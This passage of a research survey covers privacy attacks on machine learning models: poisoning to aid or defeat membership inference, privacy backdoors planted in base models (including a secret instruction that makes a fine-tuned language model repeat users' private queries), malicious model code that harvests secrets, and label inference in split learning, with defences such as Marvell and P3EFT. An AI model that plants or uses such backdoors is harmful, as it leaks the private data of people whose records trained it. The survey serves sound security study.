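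The second half of the hospital's reply, that the attacker must already know the target, is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack with an attacker who had never seen the target photograph and instead poisoned and queried with a similar one, often of the same object from another angle. With four poisons, the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. For secret numbers in text, poisoning began to help once the attacker knew more than eight tokens (about six English words) before the number. Many forms have a standard phrase of that length before the patient number. Neural phishing requires even less knowledge, since the attacker can start from a stranger's biography and fill in the details of the query at random.

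The attacker does need data that resembles the training data. When Chen and colleagues tried their wrong-label attack on CIFAR-10 with pictures of cats and airplanes from a different collection, most of the effect disappeared. The AUC rose by at most 0.07, and in some cases it fell. An outsider with generic medical text might fail in the same way against one clinic's notes, but a partner clinic or a former employee would have suitable examples.

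### Poisons that make membership tests fail

People also use membership tests as public evidence. An author may want to show that a company trained on her novel, or a patient that a hospital used her medical note without consent. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, asked whether someone could poison the training data to make such a test give the wrong answer.

Researchers first had to decide what counts as a member of the training set. Under a strict definition, a text is not a member if the set contains only a copy with one word changed, a conclusion few people would accept. Researchers have therefore proposed looser definitions that count a text as a member if the data contain a close neighbour of it. Under one of these, the two texts must share a run of seven tokens. But the model's loss does not follow any of these definitions exactly, and attackers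 exploit the difference with poisoned records.

To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a neighbour of the target and replaces tokens one at a time, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal response to the text as close as possible to its response to the target. The attacker stops as soon as the text no longer counts as a neighbour. To hide a member, the attacker starts with an unrelated text, changes it until it only just counts as a neighbour, and substitutes it for the real text.

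Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 500 texts containing personal details. They used one poison for each member and ten for each non-member, and ran five common tests. Under the seven-token definition, poisoning lowered the best test's AUC from 0.65 to 0.09, meaning that the test then ranked non-members above members more than nine times out of ten. A method that pools evidence over a whole dataset also failed. For texts that were in the data, poisoning raised its p-value from 0.007, which would count as strong evidence of use, to 0.999.

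They also proved that a better test can be easier to fool. A test's advantage is the gap between its average score for a text when that text is a member and when it is not. The sum of the test's advantages on clean and poisoned data is at most the attacker's error in imitating one kind of text with the other. If the imitation is perfect, the sum is at most zero, so a test that is right by some margin on clean data must be wrong by at least that margin on poisoned data. The proof assumes that the attacker can replace all of the target's neighbours in the data. Consistent with this result, the test that did best on clean personal data in the experiments usually did worst on poisoned data.

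The tests were poor even before poisoning, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65, and none of them used shadow models trained for the individual record. Some of the failures also depend on the definition of a member. If the attacker replaces a patient's note with a text that shares only a seven-token run with it, she still counts as a member under the definition, but a test that reports her note missing is arguably right. Likewise, ten near-copies of a note put most of its content into the data, so a test that reports the note present is arguably right even if the note is absent under an exact-match definition. The false accusations under the looser definitions are harder to attribute to the choice of definition. Someone with a grudge could plant texts that share no seven-token run with a novel and still cause a test to report that the company had trained on it.

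## Base models altered before fine-tuning

An attacker can also tamper with the base model instead of the private data. The attacker changes the weights of an ordinary pretrained model so that later fine-tuning will leak more about the private data, then uploads the model for others to use. Researchers call this hidden change a privacy backdoor. The hospital downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own notes and its own computers, and opens the finished tool to queries. The attacker then queries it like any other user. In the guessing game, the attacker now moves first by supplying the initial weights.

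Two 2024 papers with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* introduced such backdoors. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues altered a base model to make membership in the fine-tuning data easier to infer. Feng and Tramèr built a model that stores whole training records in its weights. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this route appeals to attackers because data poisoning requires write access to the fine-tuning data, which is hard to get when developers select private data strictly.

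Getting a victim to download the model may be easier. Hugging Face, a public library of models, held about 500,000 of them in 2024, and anyone with an account could add another. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *PreCurious* that a victim might mistype a model's name and download a malicious copy. An attacker could also register a package with a trusted name and a higher version number, or break into a repository and replace the file.

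| | Data poisoning | Altered base model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker writes | Training records | The model's starting weights |
| When | Before the victim trains on the data | Before the victim downloads the model, perhaps before the private records exist |
| What the victim can check | The records, by reading them or searching for duplicates and wrong labels | Where the file came from, its checksum, and how well the model performs |
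| What could undo the attack | Cleaning the data | Thousands of training steps that change the weights |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Wen and colleagues recommend that model makers publish checksums so that users can recognise a doctored copy of a well-known model. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the maker released, so it does not protect against a dishonest maker.

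### Suspected records with an abnormal loss

Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker has a list of suspected records, such as the notes of particular patients, and wants to know which of them the hospital used. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it a little further on two sets of records. D_target holds the suspected records. D_aux holds harmless records of the same general kind, which keep the model useful. For image models, the attacker minimises

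α × (average loss on D_aux) − (1 − α) × (average loss on D_target),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the attack distorts the model. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the suspected records.

As in label flipping, a record that the model gets badly wrong changes the weights far more than one it already predicts well. Fine-tuning sharply lowers a suspected record's high loss if the record is in the private data, and leaves the loss higher if it is absent. The attacker achieves this without giving the victim any mislabelled records.

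This objective brought little improvement for language models, perhaps because it is difficult to push their loss as high. Wen and colleagues therefore changed the minus sign to a plus:

α × (average loss on D_aux) + (1 − α) × (average loss on D_target).

The attacker makes the base model memorise all the suspected records before releasing it. Fine-tuning reinforces the memorisation of records that are in the private data. The model gradually forgets the others, so their loss rises.

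Wen and colleagues tested the image attack on CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, with 1,000 suspected photographs at a time. The victim fine-tuned on a random half of each dataset, and the attacker used the likelihood-ratio attack with 16 shadow models. At a 1% false-positive rate, altering the base model raised the share of members found from 19% to 50% on ImageNet and from 3% to 13% on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

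The effect on language models was much larger, even though the attacker used no shadow models and only compared losses. In the main test, Wen and colleagues mixed 1,000 records of personal details into Wikipedia text as canaries, made 500 of them the attacker's targets, and fine-tuned GPT-Neo-125M. In a medical test, they took ClinicalBERT, which other researchers had pretrained on hospital notes, and fine-tuned it on a newer collection of notes. The canaries in this test were 150 invented patients, each with a rare disease, and half were targets.

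| Model and canaries | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, ordinary base model | The same, altered base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M, varied personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo-125M, simpler invented details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |

These percentages probably overstate the danger to an ordinary patient. Wen and colleagues put each canary into the fine-tuning data ten times, whereas a hospital would usually hold a given note once. In the medical test, a 1% limit on false positives allows one at most, so the estimate depends on very few people. Both models are also small by current standards, but the attack worked on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters too, and the larger ones mostly leaked more.

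More fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either, and the attack still worked well after 20,000 steps. At the batch size Wen and colleagues used, a hospital with 20,000 notes would need 32 passes through its data to take that many steps.

The attack can also work when the attacker's list is incomplete. It found 87% of the members among the listed personal details and 66% among unlisted details that resembled them. An attacker could therefore prepare a model with made-up or stolen records in the right format and choose the real targets later.

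The victim might even prefer the altered model after testing its performance. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary ClinicalBERT had a loss of 5.01 on the newer notes, while the altered one had a loss of 1.42. After fine-tuning, the altered model still had the lower loss, at 1.28 compared with 1.48. It probably did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar text to keep it useful.

### Base models that memorise more readily

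Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, criticise the language-model attack for making the model memorise every suspected record before its release, including those that the victim never uses. This makes members and non-members harder to separate. They looked for a change that would make the model overfit only the records it later trains on.

One attack reverses a common remedy for overfitting, which is to train on slightly distorted copies of each record as well as the original. The attacker makes distorted copies of the suspected records, for example by changing 30% of the words, and trains the model to predict those copies badly. Researchers call this reversed training unlearning and normally use it to make a model forget data. The attacker stops before the loss on ordinary text exceeds a set limit. When the victim later fine-tunes on an original record, the model's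 loss on that record falls further than it otherwise would.

With the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, fully fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and personal details, the attack raised the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate from 19% to 62%. In both cases the attacker compared each record's loss before and after fine-tuning. On news articles, this comparison found only about 2% of members with or without the attack. A simpler test of the final loss did better, and the attack raised its success from 8% to 24%. An attacker who doesn't know which test suits the victim's data would find it harder to achieve these gains. Rashid and colleagues compared their altered models only with unaltered ones, so their results do not show that unlearning beats the method of Wen and colleagues.

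In an extraction test, the attacker had the first fifth of each text and asked the model for the rest. Of 500 personal records, Llama-2 completed 8 correctly without the attack and 32 with it. Repetition can greatly inflate such results. When each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, as in the tests by Wen and colleagues, the number of correct completions with the attack rose from 32 to 402.

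Both methods start from a list of suspected members or from parts of their records. The attacker in *PreCurious*, by Liu and colleagues, needs only text that resembles the private data. A model memorises more of its training data the longer it trains, so the attacker can influence the outcome by choosing how far the model has already been trained when the victim starts fine-tuning it. That choice depends on when the victim will stop.

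If the victim trains for a fixed number of passes, the attacker releases a model that has already trained for several passes on similar text, so it begins memorising the private records sooner. If the victim stops once performance on held-out text stops improving, the attacker releases a model that needs more steps to reach that point and so has more chances to memorise the records. The attacker can influence how the victim decides when to stop by recommending settings in the model's documentation, as many honest publishers do.

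Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 at a strict false-positive rate of 0.01%. The share of members found rose from 0.5% to 68% on medical papers from PubMed and from 2.6% to 93% on newspaper text. On the Enron emails it rose only from 0.3% to 2.4%, leaving nearly all members unidentified. In each case, the attacker's text came from the same collection as the victim's. Notes that similar might be available to a partner clinic but not to a stranger.

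### A trap that stores one record

All of these attacks shift the model's loss and then use it as evidence. Feng and Tramèr instead use what they call a data trap, which makes training copy a record into the model's weights, where anyone with the finished model can read it.

The simplest trap is a single unit in the first layer of a network. The unit multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results together with a bias b, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

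h = max(0, w·x + b).

Let g stand for the slope of the loss with respect to h, that is, how fast the loss rises when the unit's output rises. If the unit is active, a small change in one weight changes h in proportion to the matching number in x, and a small change in the bias changes h by the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

gradient for the weights = g × x, and gradient for the bias = g.

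Dividing the first by the second cancels g and leaves x, the complete training input. The other records in the batch do not change the result as long as none of them activates the unit, because an inactive unit has zero gradient.

Here the attacker sees only the final weights, not the gradients, but knows the starting values and can work out how far each one has moved. One step of ordinary gradient descent subtracts η × g × x from the weights and η × g from the bias, where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient with respect to the bias and x is the input. Dividing the change in each weight by the change in the bias therefore recovers the input. For example, if the input is (0.2, 0.7) and η × g is 5, the two weights fall by 1 and 3.5, and the bias falls by 5. Dividing 1 and 3.5 by 5 gives 0.2 and 0.7.

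This works only if the unit changes once. If it fires again on another record, the two updates add together and the division returns a mixture. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the trap has to close after its first catch. Feng and Tramèr arrange for the update that stores the record to do this as well. After the unit has caught an input x̂, its total for any other input x becomes

(w·x + b) − η × g × (x̂·x + 1).

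The attacker scales all inputs to between 0 and 1, so the last bracket is at least 1. In the example, if no input previously gave a total above 2, every total is now −3 or lower. The unit then outputs zero for every input, so its gradient is zero and the stored record stays unchanged for the rest of training.

The trap closes only if g is large and positive. To make g large, the attacker connects the unit to the model's output through a very large weight. When the trap fires, its signal outweighs the rest of the network, and the model confidently predicts whichever class has the strongest connection to the trap. If that class is wrong for the record, training reduces the unit's output to correct the mistake, which means that g is positive. If the class happens to be right, g is negative and the trap opens wider. With C possible classes, the chance that the trap closes is 1 − 1/C. About 99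 traps in 100 would close in a hospital model that chooses among 100 diagnoses, but only half would close in a model that answers yes or no.

The attacker also has to set the bias, which controls how easily the trap is triggered. Ideally, more than one record in the dataset activates it, but rarely two in the same batch. For 20,000 notes in batches of 16, the share of records that activate the trap should be above 1 in 20,000 and far below 1 in 16. This range is so wide that the attacker needs only a rough idea of the data.

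Most of the CIFAR-10 pictures recovered from a small image classifier with 64 traps were indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr then put traps into two widely used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. This was harder because a transformer processes a text one token at a time, so simple traps would collect single words from many different sentences. They designed groups of traps that respond to successive positions in the same sentence. They recovered questions about blackjack rules and the date of Easter almost word for word from BERT, a 2018 language model, and recognisable black-and-white pictures from an image transformer.

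A reconstruction like this cannot be dismissed as imputation. But Feng and Tramèr studied only victims who fine-tune all of a classifier's weights with plain gradient descent, and left low-rank adapters to later work. They recovered dozens of records, not a whole dataset. The traps take up space in the network and reduce its accuracy. A trap that fails to close can also ruin a transformer by sending huge gradients through it, so Feng and Tramèr used fewer traps than classes and reported only training runs in which the model remained useful.

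The attacker also needs the final weights, which a hospital might never release. Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture from a small network without the weights, using fewer than 10,000 queries, but the attacker had to feed in arbitrary numbers, which a tool that accepts only words would not allow. Membership is easier to infer from queries. A unit that responds to a single target record will change only if that record is in the training data. Checking for this change gives a membership test with no errors and, as a later section explains, a nearly exact measurement of what DP-SGD leaks.

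Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, removed some of these limits in federated learning, where several hospitals, for example, train a joint model by sending a central server weight updates instead of their notes. In the attack, a dishonest server supplies the small adapter that each hospital will train. Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which blends each gradient with earlier ones and so prevents the simple division from working. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each record its own unit and ensuring that the unit changes at most once. They arrange the adapter's output so that the next layer cancels it and the model works as usual.

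The attack reconstructed between 59% and 79% of the fine-tuning samples, with most of the meaning intact, from four models of up to 3 billion parameters. Two of the datasets contained medical questions and school mathematics problems. However, the server receives the updates after each round of training, while someone who uploads a base model and can later only chat with the fine-tuned version has much less information.

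### A hidden instruction that returns users' questions

The most serious evidence that this weaker attacker can succeed comes from *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The attacker has no list of candidate training examples, no similar data and no access to the model's weights or output probabilities. It sees only the text that the fine-tuned model generates, yet it recovers many of the users' questions in the private training data word for word.

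Companies often fine-tune chat models on user queries paired with suitable responses. The model can learn to predict the queries as well as the responses. Because it writes only responses when in use, an attacker normally can't extract what it has memorised about the queries, but the backdoor makes this possible.

Before releasing the model, the provider trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a user query from its training data that begins with a given word, and to decline when no such query exists. The model learns to answer the instruction using whatever it has learned about user queries, not just the particular queries in this training. Fine-tuning on a company's private data changes what the model has learned about user queries, and the same instruction then returns the company's queries.

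Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation for one opening word. They compared the probabilities the model used for the text following that word when answering the instruction with those it had learned for real users' queries. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 for an ordinary fine-tuned model and 0.11 for a backdoored one.

The attacker doesn't know how the private queries begin, but people start their requests in predictable ways. The 50 most common opening words in public collections began 88.5% of the queries in one test dataset and 96.4% in the other. The attacker tries these words in turn, discards those that the model mostly declines, and collects 2,000 answers for each of the rest. An answer that recurs is more likely to be a real training query.

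The tests used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each victim fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, either general requests or a mixture with many questions about finance. Fewer than 0.3% of these queries had appeared in the provider's training data. In the best case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker all the real opening words and how often each occurred, the attacker recovered 94.9% from the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally leaked more. The backdoor did not lower the models' scores on general tests.

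These percentages measure how many of the real queries appear somewhere in the attacker's collection, not how much of the model's output is genuine. With known opening words, an answer matched a real query for only about 20% to 50% of its length on average before departing from it. The attacker also needs up to 100,000 answers for fifty opening words, and the 94.9% result took a million, or 200 for every query in the dataset. An operator who limits or monitors use might notice so many requests.

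The attack depends on whether the training software computes the loss on the whole conversation or only on the response, a setting that many developers never look at. TRL, a popular package from Hugging Face, computed it on the whole conversation by default in the version that Zhang and colleagues used. Training on the whole conversation teaches the model to predict a record's features x as well as its label y. If the loss covers only the response, training doesn't reward the model for being able to reproduce the query.

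Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. They took ten answers for each opening word and measured how closely the best one matched a real query. The average match was 63.5% when training computed loss on the queries. It fell to 14.3% when training did not, and they concluded that extraction was no longer feasible. The 14.3% is also a rough imputation baseline, a measure of how well a backdoored model can guess plausible queries that it has had little chance to memorise. Most of the 63.5% was therefore leakage from the training records.

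If the hospital trains its model on notes and diagnoses as continuous text, it exposes the notes to this attack. Training the model only to output the diagnosis leaves little to extract from the notes, but it does not hide the diagnosis, which the model must still learn to predict. Zhang and colleagues did not try to extract responses, so their results do not show how much of the diagnoses an attacker could recover.

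The number of passes over the data also matters. Zhang and colleagues used five in most experiments. In a separate run, the backdoored model's answers after one or two passes matched real queries no better than an ordinary model's did after five. The match then improved steeply until about the seventh pass. A developer who trains briefly on a large dataset may therefore be much less exposed than the main results indicate, but the experiments covered only datasets of 5,000 examples.

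The attacker must also find out who has used the model. Many developers name their base model when they release a product. To identify the model when they do not, Zhang and colleagues added a second backdoor that makes it respond to a nonsense question with a fixed nonsense answer. After fine-tuning, one model gave that answer 99% of the time and another 81%, while models without the backdoor never gave it.

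### Code supplied with the model

A provider who controls the software that trains or runs the model can do more than one who controls only the weights. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, studied a provider who publishes training code. The victim runs the code on an isolated computer, so the code cannot send data out, and the attacker can only query the finished classifier.

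The malicious code changes the loss function and the structure of the model. For each training record, it makes the model memorise a matching synthetic record that only the attacker knows how to produce. To find out whether a patient's record was in the training data, the attacker queries the model with the matching synthetic record instead. Across five datasets and 13 types of network, the attack identified more than 99% of members on average at a 0.1% false-positive rate, without shadow models. The models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average.

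Because the evidence is in the synthetic records, the real ones look no more exposed than in an uncompromised model. A hospital that ran a standard membership attack on its own model would find nothing unusual. Such a test is therefore less useful when the training code comes from a stranger. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted to using outside code without inspecting it.

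An attacker can also hide code in the files that come with a base model. Many models need their own program files to run, and loading the model executes them. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face needed such files. The paper's attack, hidden in these files, searches the fine-tuning text for passwords, access keys and identity numbers and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later retrieves them through ordinary queries.

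Li and colleagues argue that altered weights alone are poorly suited to stealing such secrets, which look like random characters, occur rarely and follow no predictable opening words. With control of the code, they recovered more than 98% of the planted secrets exactly from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, even though the victim trained only low-rank adapters. They also attached a check code to each secret so that the attacker can distinguish real secrets from false ones the model generates. A victim can usefully read program files before running them, unlike billions of weights, but the attack got past the code audits that Li and colleagues tried.

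## Inferring the label of a person known to be in the data

In label inference, the attacker knows that a person's record is in the training data and has everything in it except the label y, which they try to infer. The label may be a diagnosis, a film rating, or whether the person bought something after seeing an advertisement. The attacker does not need to tamper with the data, the base model or the training code.

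Hiding membership is not enough against this attacker. Suppose that training on a woman's note raises one of the model's outputs by one unit if the label is "depression" and lowers it by one unit if the label is "bipolar disorder". The hospital has to mask a difference of one unit to hide whether her note was in the data, but a difference of two units to hide her diagnosis. A guarantee about membership therefore gives labels some protection, but, as Pradhan and colleagues point out, substantially less than its stated strength suggests.

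### How attackers know who took part

An organisation's ordinary practice may reveal who is in the data, as when a clinic trains on all its patients. In other cases the attacker supplies the features. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform knows what each user has watched, but only the company knows who went on to buy. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) explains Chrome's proposed system for reporting such purchases. The system treats the purchase as secret and adds noise to it, but advertising firms can still use the details of the click. Recommendation services similarly know a user's profile and searches, and train on private ratings.

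Two organisations that train a model together have to know which people they both hold records on. They usually identify these people with private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries common to two lists. Each side then knows who is in the training data and, during training, whose records each step uses.

### One note and two possible diagnoses

The simplest attack on a trained model is to submit the person's features and take the model's prediction as their label. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests this on advertising data from Criteo, where the label records whether someone clicked. The predictions were right almost 97% of the time. But when training included even moderate privacy protection, the attack did worse than predicting from the features alone, which works well here because so few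 people click that "no" is nearly always a good guess.

A better attack tests for the effect of training on this one record. It uses the likelihood-ratio test with one group of shadow models for each candidate label, as Tramèr and colleagues did for hidden features. The attacker measures the difference in the real model's loss between the two labels, checks which group it fits better, and combines the result with the prior odds of each label. The attacker estimates those odds from models trained without the record.

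In an invented example, a hospital trains a model on data that includes a woman's note. Among patients with notes like hers, 90% have depression and 10% have bipolar disorder. Models trained without her note predict these same probabilities, so their loss is 0.11 for depression and 2.30 for bipolar disorder. The hospital's model gives depression a probability of 80%, so its losses are 0.22 and 1.61. An attacker who picks the label with the lower loss would still guess depression. But compared with the models trained without her note, the hospital's model has a loss about 0.1 higher for depression and about 0.7 lower for bipolar disorder.

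The attacker uses the shadow models to judge whether a change of this size is evidence about her label. Suppose the loss on bipolar disorder exceeds the loss on depression by an average of 2.3 in models trained on her note labelled as depression, and by 1.4 in models trained on it labelled as bipolar disorder, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. In the hospital's model the difference is 1.39, which is about 100 times as likely if her label is bipolar disorder as if it is depression. The odds of bipolar disorder therefore move from 9 to 1 against to about 11 to 1 in favour, which raises the attacker's belief in that diagnosis from 10% to 92%.

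The two groups lie at different distances from 2.2, the difference in models trained without her record. As with label flipping, a record changes the model more when the model assigns its label a low probability, so here a label of bipolar disorder changes the model more than a label of depression does.

Applied to 1,000 patients with similar notes, the same figures separate what the features reveal from what training adds.

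| | Guessing from the notes alone | Comparing with shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 900 with depression | 900 | 888 |
| Right about the 100 with bipolar disorder | 0 | 78 |
| Right overall | 900 (90%) | 966 (97%) |

Only the gain from 90% to 97% comes from training on these people's records. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call such a gain the attack advantage and measure it in two ways because averages can mislead. The additive advantage here is under seven percentage points. But a multiplicative measure compares the attacker's beliefs about one person before and after the release, and the odds for the woman in the example changed a hundredfold.

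Experiments on ordinary finished models are less alarming than this example. In Tramèr and colleagues' census experiments, attacks on a hidden feature beat imputation only after the attacker had poisoned the data. A label may be easier to infer than a feature, because training directly raises the probability of the recorded label, but those experiments did not test this.

### Labels written as words

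In a language model's training text, the label may be a word in the middle of a note, or a preference such as "I would give it two stars". The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) describes the usual approach, in which the attacker writes out the text once for each possible value and picks the version with the lowest perplexity, a measure that rises with the average loss per token. The attacker needs to apply the same correction as before, since any medical model assigns a higher probability to "hypertension" than to the name of a rare disease.

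Free text also creates problems for the attacker that a fixed list of labels does not. A note can name several conditions, so the attacker has to test each one separately instead of choosing the most likely one. The attacker also rarely has the rest of the note word for word.

In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to summarise medical notes and studied an attacker who knows only some scattered terms from a patient's note, perhaps from her social media posts. The attacker puts the known terms, such as "hypertension" and "beta blockers", into a prompt and measures the probability the model gives to another condition. The attacker then divides this probability by the one from a shadow model trained on similar notes but not hers. A variant of the attack also uses other language models to reduce false alarms caused by conditions that commonly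 occur together. The attacker must assume that the patient's note was in the training data, since otherwise a high probability can simply reflect the data of people like her.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack identified 9.5% of the conditions that were in the notes, at a 2% false-positive rate. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the variant identified 11.5% at a 5% false-positive rate. Both results are better than chance but too weak for a confident diagnosis. At the Qwen rates, an attacker who tested 100 conditions on a patient who had three of them would get about seven wrong conditions for each right one. The attack is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular condition.

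### Gradients that give the label away

Labels can leak much more completely during training if one organisation holds the features and another holds the labels. In vertical federated learning, organisations with different information about the same people train one model without pooling their data. They often use split learning, which divides the network at a "cut layer". The organisation with the features runs the lower part, and the organisation with the labels runs the upper part.

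For each person, the feature party computes a list of numbers a from her features and sends it to the label party. The label party finishes the prediction, computes the loss and sends back its gradient with respect to a, which the feature party uses to adjust its part of the network. Neither party sends raw data, but this gradient can reveal the label.

The simplest case has two labels, y = 1 and y = 0, and an upper part consisting of a single layer. That layer computes a score s = w·a + c and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s) that the label is 1. The loss is

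L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to s is p − y. Since s changes with a at the rate w, the chain rule gives the returned gradient

g = (p − y)w.

If p is 0.3, the feature party receives −0.7w when the label is 1 and +0.3w when it is 0. Because p is always between 0 and 1, the two labels produce gradients in opposite directions. The attacker does not know w but can sort the gradients into two groups by direction. Knowing which label is rarer is usually enough to tell which group is which. For example, most people do not have any given disease, and Li and colleagues note that the share of people who buy after seeing an advertisement rarely exceeds 30%.

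When the upper part has more layers, the vector w differs from person to person. In the models that Li and colleagues examined, any two of these vectors still pointed in broadly similar directions, so the method still worked. On the Criteo data, an attacker who knew the gradient of one positive example could separate the labels perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The length of the gradient alone gave an AUC above 0.9, because the model is usually less confident about the rarer positive cases, which makes their gradients longer. On images used to diagnose skin cancer, both attacks came close to an AUC of 1.

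Some systems have no upper part to train. Each party produces a score for every class, and the label holder adds the parties' scores together. The returned gradient is p − 1 for the true class and p for each of the others, where p is the predicted probability of that class, so the only negative entry identifies the true class. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second class correct, the gradient is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, recovered every training label this way in all six datasets they tried.

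### Noise in the right direction

The label party can add noise to each gradient before returning it. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary differential privacy does not fit this exchange. It hides one person's contribution to a combined result, they argue, but here every gradient belongs to an identified person. They designed noise to make the gradients for the two labels look alike.

Noise spread evenly in all directions hides the label poorly. In the skin-cancer model, the gradient has 1,600 numbers, but the label shows up mostly along one line. Li and colleagues added a noise vector more than four times as long as the largest gradient in the batch, and the direction attack still had an AUC above 0.9. When noise of that size is spread over 1,600 dimensions, its standard deviation along any one line is only about 11% of the largest gradient's length.

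Their method, Marvell, concentrates the noise along the line that separates the average gradients for the two labels, and can use different amounts for each label. It tries to minimise K, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the noisy gradients for label 1 and those for label 0. Li and colleagues prove that, when K is below 4, no attack on a single gradient can have an AUC above

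1/2 + √K/2 − K/8.

For K = 0.04, the limit is 0.595. With strong noise, Marvell reduced the AUC of both attacks on the skin-cancer model to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. At the same model performance, it almost always leaked less than evenly spread noise.

The proof covers one gradient at a time, but training usually uses each record many times. The noise has a mean of zero, so an attacker who averages the gradients from 20 passes might reduce it by a factor of about 4.5, although the true gradient also changes between passes. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could use old gradients in this way.

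### What the feature party's half learns

Even if the gradients were completely protected, the feature party would still have the trained lower part of the model, and training has made its outputs useful for predicting the label. In the attack by Fu and colleagues, the attacker adds a small classifier on top of this lower part and trains the two together on a few known labels, which a company might, for example, buy from its own employees.

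In one test, each party held half of every CIFAR-10 photograph. With 40 known labels, the attacker correctly labelled 80% of the 50,000 training photographs. A network of the same design that had not taken part in the joint training labelled 17% correctly with the same 40 labels. The attacker raised its result to 85% by exaggerating its updates during training so that the upper part relied more on the attacker's features. Fu and colleagues tried four defences, including noisy and compressed gradients, and none was effective against these attacks.

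*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for known labels. The attacker sorts its own records into clusters, then tries different ways of assigning labels to them. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares the gradient with the one from the real training. The assignment with the closest match is probably right. Ten labels allow more than 3.6 million assignments, so the attack breaks the problem into two-label comparisons. The number of comparisons grows only with the cube of the number of labels. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy 50% to 90% better than that of earlier attacks without known labels.

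### Fine-tuning a model that somebody else hosts

The same problem arises when companies fine-tune a large language model through a provider's online interface. Some providers require customers to upload all their training data, including the labels. Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, studied a more flexible interface that lets customers keep the labels to themselves. A bank, for example, might send the text of public social media profiles but keep the matching financial records.

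The bank sends a text and the current weights of its low-rank adapters. The provider runs the large model and returns the activations, the model's internal representation of the text. The bank computes the loss with its own small final layer and sends the gradient back, which the provider uses to compute how the adapters should change. The provider is in the same position as the feature party in split learning. Although the adapters contained less than 0.1% of the model's weights, both the gradients and the activations clustered by label.

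The proposed protection, P3EFT, uses the linearity of backpropagation to hide the gradients. For a fixed text and fixed adapters, the answer for the sum of two gradients is the sum of the answers for each. The bank can therefore add a large random vector z to the gradient it sends one provider, subtract z from the gradient it sends another, and average the two answers to get the correct one. If one entry of the gradient is −0.7 and the matching entry of z is 40, the providers receive 39.3 and −40.7. A classifier trained on these disguised gradients was right at most 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

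With a single provider, the bank sends several random vectors and keeps secret the coefficients that combine them into the true gradient. The provider may still be able to recover the gradient by comparing the adapter weights before and after an update. Zmushko and colleagues therefore recommend sending consecutive steps to different servers.

The activations need separate protection. The bank trains two sets of adapters and mixes their outputs using secret weights. It also penalises each set if a simple classifier could predict the label from its outputs. In the results below, leakage is the highest score any of three attacks reached during training. Guessing would score about 50 on the first two tasks and about 33 on the others, which have three labels.

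| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with P3EFT | Leakage, ordinary fine-tuning | Leakage with P3EFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, sentiment of film reviews | 97.4% | 95.8% | 99.3 | 68.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, whether a text answers a question | 95.0% | 94.7% | 85.5 | 62.9 |
| Flan-T5 Large, whether one sentence follows from another | 90.5% | 90.1% | 85.9 | 40.0 |
| DeBERTa XXLarge, the same task | 91.9% | 86.9% | 91.5 | 37.4 |

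A simpler option is to leave the large model unchanged and train only the final layer, locally. The provider then receives no information about the labels beyond what the texts contain. This gave 94.6% accuracy on the film reviews, only 1.2 points below P3EFT, but 77.0% on the question task, far below P3EFT. However, P3EFT has no formal limit on leakage, and Zmushko and colleagues did not test what a provider could learn from several training runs on overlapping data.

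### Labels that the features already reveal

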